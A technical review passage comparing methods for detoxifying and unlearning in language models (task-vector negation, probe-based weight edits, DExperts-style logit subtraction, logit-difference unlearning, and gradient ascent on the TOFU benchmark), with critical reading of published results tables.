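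Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees. A direction at 20 degrees has an eigenvalue of 0.88 and counts as shared. At 30 degrees the eigenvalue is 0.75, and the direction counts as unique. If P_shared is the projection onto all the shared directions, the edited model is

θ − λ(τ − P_shared τ)

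where θ again stands for the model's weights.

This measure can detect overlap that the cosine between whole task vectors misses. If two changes produce output in the same direction but respond to perpendicular inputs, their cosine is zero, even though their column spaces are identical and the eigenvalue is 1. Some evidence suggests that unrelated fine-tunes overlap in this way. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) analyzed 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, trained on different tasks, and found most of their information in 16 or fewer directions per layer.

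The drawback is that the column space doesn't record sign. Llama-2-Chat and the toxic anti-expert might change the same output direction in opposite ways, one away from insults and the other toward them. The method would treat that direction as shared and leave it unchanged, although it may be the one a developer most wants to edit. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that sign matters for toxicity. It examined the vectors that a small Qwen3 model adds together to form its output, and found that some vectors it had classified as non-toxic promoted swear words when their weights were negative.

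A second problem is that the formula fails when a task vector has full rank. A LoRA adapter changes a limited number of directions, but full fine-tuning, which Meta used for Llama-2-Chat, normally changes all of them. For a square matrix of full rank, UUᵀ leaves every vector unchanged, so every toxic direction would count as shared and nothing would remain to subtract. The researchers presumably kept only the strongest directions, but their description of the method gives no rule for choosing them.

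That choice can decide the result. On average, a projection keeps the same fraction of a random vector's squared length as it keeps of the dimensions. Many of the vectors inside Llama-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so a projection that keeps 3,500 of them gives a random direction an eigenvalue of about 0.85, and that direction could count as shared by chance.

### Do the shared directions carry general ability?

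If the shared directions carry general ability, adding them to a model should help it with other tasks. Damirchi and colleagues tested this on CLIP. They extracted the part shared by the task vectors for three large image datasets and added it to the original model. Accuracy on ImageNet, which was not one of the three, rose by just over half a point. Adding the unique parts had almost no effect.

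In a larger test, the researchers held out one of ten tasks at a time and combined vectors from other tasks, fitting a coefficient for each vector on the held-out task's training data. Average accuracy was 46.7 percent for the original model, 58.3 with whole task vectors, 55.3 with unique components and 61.5 with shared components. However, the shared components had the advantage of more coefficients to fit, because the researchers extracted one component for each pair of task vectors and there are many more pairs than vectors.

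These results support the decomposition in image models. The paper has no similar test for Llama-2, where the researchers use the shared part only to decide what not to subtract.

### Adding more fine-tunes

For more than two task vectors, the paper's formula multiplies all the projections together. The threshold of 0.85 then becomes stricter with every vector. If each column space is a line and every pair of lines meets at the same angle θ, the eigenvalue for k vectors is cosᵏθ. The largest angle that counts as shared is:

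| Task vectors compared | Largest shared angle |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23° |
| 3 | 19° |
| 8 (the toxic vector and seven others) | 11.5° |
| 11 (the toxic vector and ten others) | 10° |

With a large pool, almost nothing would count as shared, and the method would turn into plain negation.

For the toxicity experiment, however, the researchers report applying the method "iteratively". They probably compared the toxic vector with one model at a time, removing the overlap each time. If so, the limit stays at 23 degrees, and each additional model can only remove more of the toxic vector. A direction then counts as shared if it appears in any of the other fine-tunes, whereas the product formula requires it to appear in all of them.

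The results fit this reading, because larger pools better preserved accuracy on the control tasks. Damirchi and colleagues found the best balance between toxicity and control accuracy with all ten models. Control accuracy was worst when the pool held only Llama-2-Chat and an uncensored version of it. Pool size can't be the only factor, since using Llama-2-Chat alone hurt control accuracy less.

They also report that with larger pools, control accuracy declined more slowly as subtraction strength rose. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing more from the toxic vector shortens it, so the same strength produces a smaller edit. A fair comparison would set the strength for each pool so that toxicity falls to the same level.

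The threshold had the expected effect on the control tasks. Lowering it to 0.8 makes more directions count as shared. Control accuracy then stayed stable, but toxicity remained relatively high even at strengths of 4.5 to 5. With a threshold well above 0.85, accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply as the strength increased. Because raising the threshold toward 1 brings the method close to plain negation, this result is the paper's best evidence that leaving out the shared directions protects the model.

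### Where the damage falls

The main comparison uses four control tasks. Three of them, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and MMLU, also appeared in the experiments on LLaMA-7B. The fourth, TydiQA, tests question answering in several languages. Damirchi and colleagues copied every row except their own from *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a different way to edit weights.

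In the table, lower toxicity and higher control scores are better. "Feature subtraction" subtracts a toxic direction from the model's last layer as it generates text. Contrastive decoding is also applied during generation.

| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Control average | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 | 14.6 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 48.1 |
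| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.7 | 34.4 | 22.9 | 9.0 | 27.5 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Plain negation | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 | 14.7 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 43.4 |
| Contrastive decoding | 73.5 | 14.6 | 35.6 | 13.0 | 39.0 | 41.2 | 49.1 |
| Feature subtraction | 53.5 | 15.9 | 21.6 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 33.7 | 21.3 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 | 14.4 | 37.7 | 41.7 | 45.6 |
| Unique component, ToxiGen vector | 32.1 | – | 34.2 | 14.9 | 37.8 | 39.5 | 44.4 |
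| Unique component, RealToxicityPrompts vector | – | 5.9 | 34.7 | 14.5 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 48.1 |

Plain negation lowered the model's scores by 8.9 points on BBH, 4.7 on TydiQA and 3.9 on MMLU, but did not lower its score on GSM8K. The MMLU loss is nearly a quarter of the model's lead over guessing, which makes it worse than it looks.

The GSM8K score didn't stay stable just because the model was too weak at math to get worse, since ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 9.0. Feature subtraction raised the GSM8K score slightly but cut the BBH score by more than half. A researcher who used only GSM8K as a control would have concluded that both methods were harmless.

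Subtracting only the unique component avoided most of the damage to BBH but only about half of the damage to MMLU. TydiQA returned to its original score with one toxic vector but recovered by only one point with the other. The two edits did not protect the same abilities, which suggests that the method does not cleanly separate toxicity from general ability.

The drop in ToxiGen toxicity, from 73.1 with plain negation to 32.1 with the unique component, may not come from the decomposition. Wang, Yue and colleagues seem to have built their task vector from Jigsaw, a different collection of toxic comments, while Damirchi and colleagues trained their anti-expert on ToxiGen itself. The two rows therefore differ in training data as well as method, and the table has no row for plain negation of the ToxiGen vector.

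The comparison with Model Surgery has a similar flaw. The 32.1 and 5.9 come from two separately edited models, each tested on the kind of text its anti-expert was trained on. Model Surgery produced one model that did well on both tests, with a slightly higher control average than either of those two.

Damirchi and colleagues also left out the original table's perplexity column. In that table, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.10 to 7.69 with plain negation and to 6.53 with Model Surgery. They give no perplexity for their own edits, so we can't tell whether some of the reduction in toxicity came from less fluent text.

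### Editing with a trained probe

Model Surgery needs no anti-expert. It uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run comments from Jigsaw through the model, average the internal state over each comment, and train the probe to tell toxic comments from non-toxic ones. The probe was right about 90 percent of the time on new comments. It supplies a direction w that points toward toxic text.
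2. Look at the model's gate matrices, whose rows act as switches. A row turns on when the internal state x points in a similar direction. Of the 352,256 rows in the model, choose the 16,384 that point most nearly opposite to w.
3. Add αw to each chosen row, with α = 1.08.

A chosen row v originally responded to x with the value v·x. After the edit, it responds with

(v + αw)·x = v·x + α(w·x)

When the text is toxic, w·x is large, so switches that used to stay off turn on and push the output away from toxicity, but w·x should be close to zero when the model is answering a math problem. Wang, Yue and colleagues checked this with prompts from the control tasks and found that w was almost at right angles to the internal states those prompts produced. This tests the claim more directly than comparing task vectors, because it uses the inputs on which the model should stay the same.

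The edit changes 67 million weights, about 1 percent of the model. It took half an hour and 29.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 6.9 hours and 38.1 gigabytes for making a task vector. Damirchi and colleagues' method also requires training a toxic model first, though it doesn't need access to internal states.

When the researchers replaced w with a random vector, the control average fell to 35.1, compared with 34.9 when they used w. If the two vectors were equally long, which the paper doesn't state, most of the one-point loss came from the size of the change. The random vector reduced toxicity much less than w did, to 76.9 on ToxiGen and 41.2 on RealToxicityPrompts.

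Adding w to randomly chosen rows reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts to 15.0, most of the way to the full method's 5.2, but only to 74.5 on ToxiGen. The two benchmarks evidently measure different things, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the other.

Some of the published outputs are harmless because they make little sense. After a list of insults about Chinese people, the edited model wrote about getting in the car and reaching China in ten minutes. A toxicity classifier would count this as an improvement, and none of the four control tasks would penalize it.

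### Larger and newer models

All of Damirchi and colleagues' toxicity results come from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that solved only about 15 percent of GSM8K problems, so they can't show how the same edit would affect a model that is strong at math. In the robot policies that Wang and colleagues edited, removing overlap did not make subtraction selective.

Model Surgery's results changed with model size. In Llama-2-70B, it lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 43.5 to 11.8, but toxicity on ToxiGen fell only from 84.2 to 67.7, less than half the drop in Llama-2-7B. The control average fell by 1.2 points. In Mistral-7B, which is about the same size as Llama-2-7B, ToxiGen toxicity fell from 83.1 to 32.5 and the control average fell by half a point. Results in one model therefore don't reliably predict results in another.

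Duan and colleagues tested a related method on newer models. It works like ProFS, except that it pools the toxic directions from all layers and keeps only those most strongly associated with a list of offensive words. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions at right angles to the toxic ones. Toxicity in the table is the average classifier score on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: edited | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: toxic directions removed | Perplexity: random directions removed |
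|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.38 | 13.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 11.16 | 12.57 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 10.14 | 10.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 17.37 | 17.57 |

Removing random directions barely changed toxicity and raised perplexity more than removing toxic ones in all four models. The increase in perplexity from removing toxic directions therefore doesn't show that toxicity and language ability share the same directions, since deleting any set of that size seems to do harm. Adding a random vector to the weights usually does little damage, but deleting a direction removes all of the matrix's output along it, and a random set probably includes part of what the model uses for common words. Duan and colleagues measured general ability only by text quality, so their results don't show whether reasoning would again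 suffer more than arithmetic.

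## Subtracting a toxic model's next-word scores

Subtracting logits doesn't change the main model's weights, so a developer can switch the correction off at any time. The output can still get worse, because a toxic model's logits reflect grammar and subject matter as well as toxicity. Liu and colleagues tested their method, DExperts, with and without a matched counterpart to the toxic model. They also tested the counterpart by itself, which Gao and colleagues did not do for OPT.

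### The two formulas

The main model was GPT-2 Large. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two more copies of GPT-2 on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no rater had called toxic. Both sets come from the same source, so the expert is a matched counterpart to the anti-expert, though it was trained on about nine times as many comments.

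The anti-expert-only version uses (1 + α)z − αz⁻, and the paired version uses z + α(z⁺ − z⁻). The paired formula multiplies each token's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The main experiment uses α = 2, so a token three times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert has its probability multiplied by nine before rescaling.

Suppose the next token is "the", an insult or "kind". The table gives the logits, with probabilities in brackets where they matter.

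| | "the" | insult | "kind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, z | 4 (79%) | 2 (11%) | 2 (11%) |
| Anti-expert, z⁻ | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert, z⁺ | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-expert only, α = 2 | 4 (50%) | −2 (0.1%) | 4 (50%) |
| Paired, α = 2 | 4 (88%) | −6 (below 0.1%) | 2 (12%) |

Both formulas nearly eliminate the insult. But with the anti-expert only, the probability of "the" falls from 79 to 50 percent, even though all three models give it the same logit. It falls because the logit for "kind" rises from 2 to 4. The anti-expert gives "kind" a lower logit than the main model does, and the formula raises the word's logit as if toxicity explained the gap. But the expert gives "kind" the same low logit as the anti-expert, so the gap is there because the word is rarer in online comments. The paired formula leaves "kind" at 2 because the expert and anti-expert agree on it.

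### What the expert saved

Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, according to Google's Perspective classifier. They used a larger GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the generated text. The last two columns show the number of distinct words and distinct three-word phrases, relative to the length of the text.

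| System | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct three-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Expert by itself | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Paired, small models | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Paired, large models | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Subtracting the anti-expert alone doubled perplexity and made the text more repetitive. Adding the large expert avoided about three quarters of the increase in perplexity and nearly all of the added repetition. It also reduced toxicity further at the same α. To match that reduction, the anti-expert alone would need a higher α, which would probably damage the text even more.

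The expert by itself was only slightly less toxic than GPT-2, and its text had a higher perplexity than the paired system's. So most of the improvement comes from the difference between the two paired models rather than from the expert alone.

Liu and colleagues trained one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, then tried to get positive continuations of prompts that had always led GPT-2 to negative text. The positive model alone succeeded 43.8 percent of the time, but it tended to turn every text toward films, and its perplexity was 64.3. The system that used both models succeeded 36.4 percent of the time, with a perplexity of 45.8. Both models had learned to write about films, so subtracting one from the other should remove most of that habit.

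Without the positive expert, the success rate was only 4.4 percent. That version used a lower α (2.0 instead of 3.2), but Liu and colleagues point out that moving away from negative text gives little guidance toward positive text. An expert can therefore both cancel what the models share and supply the desired behavior.

The method needs only the main model's output. Liu and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's public interface, which returned scores for only the 100 most likely tokens. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5 to 11.1 percent, but they report no fluency scores for that test. In the GPT-2 experiments, human raters found the paired system as fluent as GPT-2, but nobody tested whether its factual accuracy or reasoning had declined.

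### Promoting absurd tokens

Subtracting an anti-expert can promote tokens that make no sense in context, as in the earlier example with an ungrammatical word. With (1 + α)z − αz⁻, this happens when the toxic model assigns such a token an even lower probability than the main model does.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, studied this problem with a bad model that nobody had trained to be bad. They improved a large model's writing by subtracting the log-probabilities of a much smaller model from the same family, which is more prone to repetition and to drifting off topic. Their score for a token is

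log P_large − log P_small

This is the extreme case of the anti-expert-only formula, (1 + α)z − αz⁻. As α grows, the formula ranks tokens increasingly by z − z⁻, and the main model's own ranking has less and less effect.

"Contrastive Decoding: Open-ended Text Generation as Optimization" notes that small models "are not always mistaken", since they also capture simple grammar and common sense. Penalizing everything a small model favors can go wrong in two ways. In one example, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the small model's probability was about 37,500 times lower. "NetMessage" therefore got the highest score, ahead of the correct answer, "1961". In another, the text had reached "unic", and both models were about 99 percent sure that "orn" came next. The difference between their scores was almost zero, so the correct ending ranked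 below bad ones.

Their remedy is a *plausibility constraint*, which at each step keeps only the tokens that the large model gives at least one tenth the probability of its top choice. This rules out "NetMessage". It also fixes "unicorn", because when the right token has a probability of 99 percent, no other token can reach the 9.9 percent cutoff.

Without the constraint, perplexity on GPT-2 XL rose from 17.8 to about 200,000. A measure of similarity to human writing, on which 1 is best, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Diversity rose from 0.89 to the maximum of 1.0 because incoherent text rarely repeats itself.

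DExperts has a similar safeguard. Before combining any logits, it finds the nucleus, the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90 percent of the main model's probability, and excludes all other tokens. This would exclude the ungrammatical word in the earlier example, which had a probability below 0.1 percent.

The mask and the expert solve different problems. In the example with "the" and "kind", the nucleus contains all three tokens, because "the" and the insult together hold just under 90 percent, so the mask doesn't stop "the" from falling to 50 percent. Liu and colleagues presumably used the same mask for the anti-expert-only version, so its perplexity must have doubled because plausible tokens were reordered, not because absurd ones were let in.

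A mask also limits what subtraction can remove. If the main model gives an insult a 95 percent probability, the nucleus contains only that word, and no value of α can change the output.

*Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes an error that passes through such filters, called "obvious blindness". Asked a simple question whose clues point to bees, both a small and a large model favor "bees", but only the large one also gives some weight to "invertebrates". Subtracting the small model's scores then ranks "invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates don't fit the clues. A stricter filter would prevent some of these errors but also make the text less varied.

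One explanation treats subtraction as extrapolation. If a token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, subtracting a small model's logits from a large model's estimates those of a much larger one. For example, subtracting half of a 70-million-parameter model's logits from those of a 6.9-billion-parameter model would imitate a model with about 680 billion parameters. The estimate fails when the relationship isn't linear, as is probably the case for "bees", which a larger model would still favor.

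Chang and colleagues also warn that when the two models have different training data, subtraction reverses the weaker one's tendencies. If the weaker model generates "Biden" more often than "Trump", the combined system will generate "Trump" more, even where that makes a sentence false. An anti-expert trained on toxic comments will have many such tendencies unrelated to toxicity.

### One-sided subtraction

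Another way to avoid promoting absurd tokens is never to raise a logit. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, used this approach to make the chat version of Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They trained the model further on the books to make a "reinforced" model, which plays the part of the anti-expert, and computed

z − α·max(z⁻ − z, 0)

with α = 5. The formula lowers a token's logit if the reinforced model scores it higher than the original does, and otherwise leaves the logit alone.

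In the earlier example with α = 2, this gives logits of 4, −2 and 2. "The" gets a probability of 88 percent and "kind" gets 12 percent, almost the same as in the paired version, even though this version uses no expert.

One-sided subtraction still penalizes harmless words that the anti-expert uses more often than the main model does. Suppose the main model gives a harmless slang word a logit of 2, while the anti-expert and its paired model, both trained on comments, give it 4. The paired formula leaves the logit at 2, but the one-sided formula lowers it to −2. One-sided subtraction prevents unwanted promotion, but it doesn't cancel what the anti-expert shares with similar models.

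Subtraction can also fail to suppress what it targets. Suppose the original model's logits are 5 for "Ron" and 4 for "Hermione", and the reinforced model, which has had more training on the books, gives them 5 and 6. Subtraction lowers only the logit for "Hermione", so "Ron" becomes more likely than before. Eldan and Russinovich also saw a problem with prompts that already name a main character. The original model then gives the answer such a high probability that the extra training changes almost nothing, which leaves little to subtract.

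They therefore added a second step. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions specific to the books and suggested generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They ran the original model on the altered text to get next-token scores, then subtracted the amount by which the reinforced model had raised each token's score. They fine-tuned the original model to predict the highest-scoring token at each position when given the unaltered text. The finished model runs by itself, with no extra computation per token.

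The next table shows the effect of this fine-tuning. Familiarity is a score for how much the model's completions reveal about the books. Ability is the average accuracy on seven tests of common sense, reading and science.

| Fine-tuning steps | Familiarity | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 61.9% |
| 20 | 0.040 | 61.9% |
| 60 | 0.017 | 61.1% |
| 120 | 0.007 | 60.5% |

The first 20 steps removed 86 percent of the familiarity with no measurable loss of ability. The next 100 steps removed most of the rest and lowered ability by 1.4 points. Raising the subtraction strength in image models and robot policies had a similar effect, and removing the last part of the target did the most damage.

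Subtraction without replacing names failed completely on basic prompts, such as one asking for Harry Potter's best friends. Replacing names without subtraction could reach the same low familiarity, but average ability fell to about 58.9 percent. So subtraction helped mainly by reducing the loss of ability for the same amount of forgetting.

None of the seven tests covers other fantasy novels or boarding-school stories, where unintended forgetting seems most likely. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that the model may also forget related material, such as the Wikipedia article about the books. The model also retained some knowledge of the books, and still named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools.

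### An assistant that knows only what to forget

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a single model, but trains it to have as little shared competence as possible. The method, unlearning from logit difference, trains a small assistant model to predict the text correctly on the forget set and to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability on the retain set.

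Equal probabilities mean equal logits, and subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. If the forget set is a biography of Isaac Newton, the assistant should give "physicist" a high probability after "Isaac Newton was a famous", and subtracting its logits makes the main model less likely to produce that word. For the same sentence about Aristotle, the assistant's logits should all be equal, so the main model's answer should not change.

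Ji and colleagues argue that this is easier than training the main model to forget. No retain set can cover all the knowledge the main model should keep, but the assistant doesn't need any of that knowledge. They built the assistant from the first 8 of the main model's 32 layers and trained only a LoRA adapter with about 20 million parameters.

They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. An overall score for retained knowledge, which includes real authors and general facts, stayed at 0.62 whether the model had to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the invented authors. For questions about the remaining invented authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 98.2 percent before any forgetting, and 98.3, 93.4 and 85.9 percent after forgetting 1, 5 and 10 percent. These questions have the same format as the ones to forget and differ only in their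 facts, so any remaining shared component should do the most damage here.

The choice of training data supports that explanation. Ji and colleagues added paraphrases of the forget set for the assistant to learn, and altered versions with wrong facts, for which it had to give every possible next word the same score. The table shows results from a separate set of runs on forgetting 10 percent of the authors. Forget quality is a p-value, and a value above 0.05 means that a statistical test found no significant difference between the edited model and one retrained without the forgotten authors.

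| Added training data | Forget quality | Overall retained knowledge | Overlap on remaining authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000001 | 0.53 | 34.1% |
| Wrong facts only | 0.000000001 | 0.63 | 84.1% |
| Paraphrases only | 0.51 | 0.55 | 72.3% |
| Both | 0.52 | 0.62 | 86.4% |

The wrong-fact versions match the forget set in subject and format but lack its true facts, so training the assistant to give flat next-word scores on them forces it to learn the facts without the format. The paraphrases seem to help by making the assistant recognize the same facts in other wording. With neither, the method severely damaged performance on the remaining authors, so training on a retain set was not enough by itself.

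In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on passages from Harry Potter and then removed its ability to reproduce them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 9.81 to 9.95, and average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 66.93 to 66.85 percent. Eldan and Russinovich's edit reduced general performance more, but they were trying to remove knowledge of a whole fictional world from a model that had been trained on it throughout pretraining.

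### When the difference recovers a retrained model

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, apply the paired formula to unlearning. They fine-tune one small model on the forget set and another on the retain set, then subtract the difference between them from a larger model:

log P − α(log A_forget − log A_retain)

They show that this would work perfectly if the difference between the small models were m times the difference between the large model and a version retrained without the forget set. Setting α = 1/m would then cancel the forget set's influence exactly and give the retrained model's output. Real models will meet this condition only approximately, since m would have to be the same for every token and every prompt.

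They used a pair of Llama-2-7B models to correct Llama-2-13B, which had learned a set of BBC news articles. On questions about the articles it should keep, the corrected model scored 43.9, compared with 46.2 for a retrained model and 34.3 for NPO with a retain set. On questions about the articles it should forget, the corrected model scored 36.4 and the retrained model 38.1. The paired method came close to retraining on both sets of questions, although the researchers chose the best of four subtraction strengths.

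The method needs a small model that was never trained on the forget set. Suriyakumar and colleagues could meet this condition for news published after Llama-2's training data ended, but not for Harry Potter, so they left the books out. The condition is even harder to meet for toxicity, because almost any model pretrained on internet text has learned from a lot of toxic text.

### Repeating DExperts

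*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) repeated the DExperts experiment on GPT-2 Small with the original expert and anti-expert. On RealToxicityPrompts, toxic outputs fell from 4.2 percent to zero. These rates are much lower than Liu and colleagues' because the model generated only one continuation per prompt instead of 25.

On ToxiGen, whose prompts are designed to elicit hateful statements without slurs, 1.5 percent of DExperts' outputs were classified as toxic. The classifier is weak at detecting implicit hate, so the true rate may be higher. The toxic outputs included stereotypes presented as facts, coded language, and compliments that implied an insult. Surana and colleagues suggest that the anti-expert, trained mostly on openly abusive comments, had learned too little about subtler kinds of toxicity. They didn't run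 unmodified GPT-2 on ToxiGen, so the result doesn't show how much DExperts helped there.

They had to lower α from 2.0 to 1.5 and add a repetition penalty to make the text more natural. This suggests some loss of fluency even with a matched expert, but they didn't measure perplexity or diversity.

Generating a continuation took 2.0 seconds, up from 0.2. Running three models of the same size should take about three times as long as running one, so much of the tenfold increase probably comes from the implementation. Liu and colleagues reported an increase from 0.094 to 0.186 seconds with small experts and to 0.334 seconds with large ones.

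Generation took 2.0 seconds in the first test, with a limit of 20 new tokens, and 3.2 seconds on ToxiGen, with a limit of 30. The higher limit would by itself raise the time to about 3.0 seconds. Surana and colleagues interpret the longer time as the system working harder on difficult prompts and still failing, but DExperts performs the same calculation for every token, however difficult the prompt.

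*DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found a much greater loss of fluency when it re-tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large with an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic prompts. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 56.7 to 8.9 percent, but perplexity rose from 27.3 to 74.4. In the original experiment, perplexity with DExperts was 32.4. The toxic prompts may explain part of the gap, because they make the main model more likely to choose toxic words, which requires a larger correction. The paper's own method, which shifts the model's internal states toward non-toxic text, raised perplexity to only 37.8. It added 14 percent to the running time, compared with 246 percent for DExperts.

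### Effects on knowledge and newer models

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used MMLU to measure how DExperts affects factual knowledge. In the table, toxicity is the share of ToxiGen prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and perplexity is for generated text.

| Model | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: DExperts | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: DExperts | MMLU: original | MMLU: DExperts |
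|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% | 48% | 17.5 | 18.1 | 31.8 | 30.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 59% | 45% | 7.5 | 10.6 | 40.9 | 37.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 60% | 16.7 | 26.7 | 34.1 | 35.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 29% | 10.7 | 28.2 | 39.3 | 36.8 |

The MMLU score fell in three of the four models. Llama-2-7B's margin above chance shrank by about a fifth, nearly as much as with plain negation in the table that Damirchi and colleagues compiled. Logit subtraction can therefore reduce the knowledge in the output even though the main model's weights still contain all of it. One likely reason is noise, since models trained on online comments can differ arbitrarily in how they score A and C as answers to a physics question, and α multiplies any difference.

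OPT-6.7B's MMLU score rose while its perplexity increased by 60 percent, so a knowledge test alone would not have shown the damage. Falcon-7B had the largest drop in toxicity and the largest rise in perplexity.

Shao and colleagues' own method cleans training data with a one-sided subtraction. A Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters rewrites hateful texts in milder words. At each step, the method lowers the scores of tokens that a small toxic model favors more than the rewriting model does. When the two models' predictions differ greatly, it lowers more scores and lowers them further. Other models then train on the rewritten text and run at normal speed.

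After GPT-2 XL trained on text rewritten with a prompt alone, it produced toxic continuations for 48 percent of test prompts. Adding only subtraction to the rewriting step reduced this to 26 percent. Perplexity rose from 15.8 to 15.9, the MMLU score fell from 31.1 to 31.0, and the diversity of three-word phrases stayed at 0.32.

The full method, which also generates several rewrites and selects for low toxicity and similar meaning, reached 18 percent in the main comparison. But perplexity rose to 21.5, and the diversity of three-word phrases fell to 0.22, less than half the original model's 0.46.

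## Training a model against its own answers: gradient ascent and NPO

Gradient ascent and NPO use neither an anti-expert nor a matched counterpart, so only the loss function or the choice of training data can protect shared competence.

### The TOFU benchmark

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark of invented authors that Ji and colleagues used. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each one. In a trial run, the authors were too alike. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, and many of their book titles contained "echoes", "shadows", "tides" or "whispers". For the final version, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, genre and other details in advance to make them more varied.

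Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data about all 200 fictional authors. An unlearning method must then remove what the model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of them (1, 5 or 10 percent). Because these authors appear only in the fine-tuning data, perfect forgetting would produce a model like one fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, called the retain model.

Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test that compares the edited model with the retain model. For each question about a forgotten author, the researchers divide the average probability of five wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right answer. The wrong answers keep the sentence but change the fact, such as "Historical Fiction" to "Romance". A model that knows the fact gets a low ratio. The test compares the two models' ratios, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as success. This is easier to reach with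 2 forgotten authors than with 20, because the test is less able to detect a difference with 40 questions than with 400.

The benchmark measures collateral damage with *model utility*, which combines nine results from three measures on each of three sets of questions. The sets cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts. The score is a harmonic mean, so one low result can reduce it sharply. With eight results of 0.8 and one of 0.05, the ordinary average would be 0.72, but the harmonic mean is 0.30.

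Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent and three alternatives that also used the retain set. None reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the smallest task. On the larger tasks, the models that scored well on forgetting had become unusable. Some wrote gibberish after two passes through the data, and one answered a question about an author's career with a phrase ending in "running running running".

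The damage was worst for knowledge most similar to what was being removed. When the researchers combined gradient ascent with training on the retain set to remove 10 invented authors, scores fell sharply for the other invented authors, fell less for real authors, and hardly changed for world facts.

TOFU is still in use in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), which selects its settings by the harmonic mean of forget quality and utility, because either score alone can favor a model that has collapsed or one that has barely forgotten anything.

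### Why gradient ascent collapses

Ordinary training minimizes −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. This loss reaches its minimum of zero at p = 1. Gradient ascent instead minimizes log p, which has no lowest value. It is −4.6 when p is 1 percent, −13.8 when p is one in a million, and keeps falling as p approaches zero. Further training therefore still lowers the loss, however thoroughly the model has forgotten an answer.

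Gradient ascent makes this worse because its updates are largest for answers the model has already nearly stopped giving. For a single token with probability p, each training step changes the token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. In ordinary training, this factor shrinks as the model learns, from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Gradient ascent uses the same factor with the opposite sign, so its updates grow as the token becomes less likely, from 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.99 at p = 0.01.

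Zhang and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent can move a model away from its starting point at a constant speed. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Garg and colleagues later proved that gradient ascent drives values inside a transformer's feedforward layers toward infinity. This probably happened to the GPT-2 model whose perplexity passed ten billion.

On the smallest TOFU task, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth training step and then dropped drastically, because a model producing gibberish is easy to tell apart from the retain model, which writes good English. A developer could stop at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it came.

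### Deriving NPO from preference training

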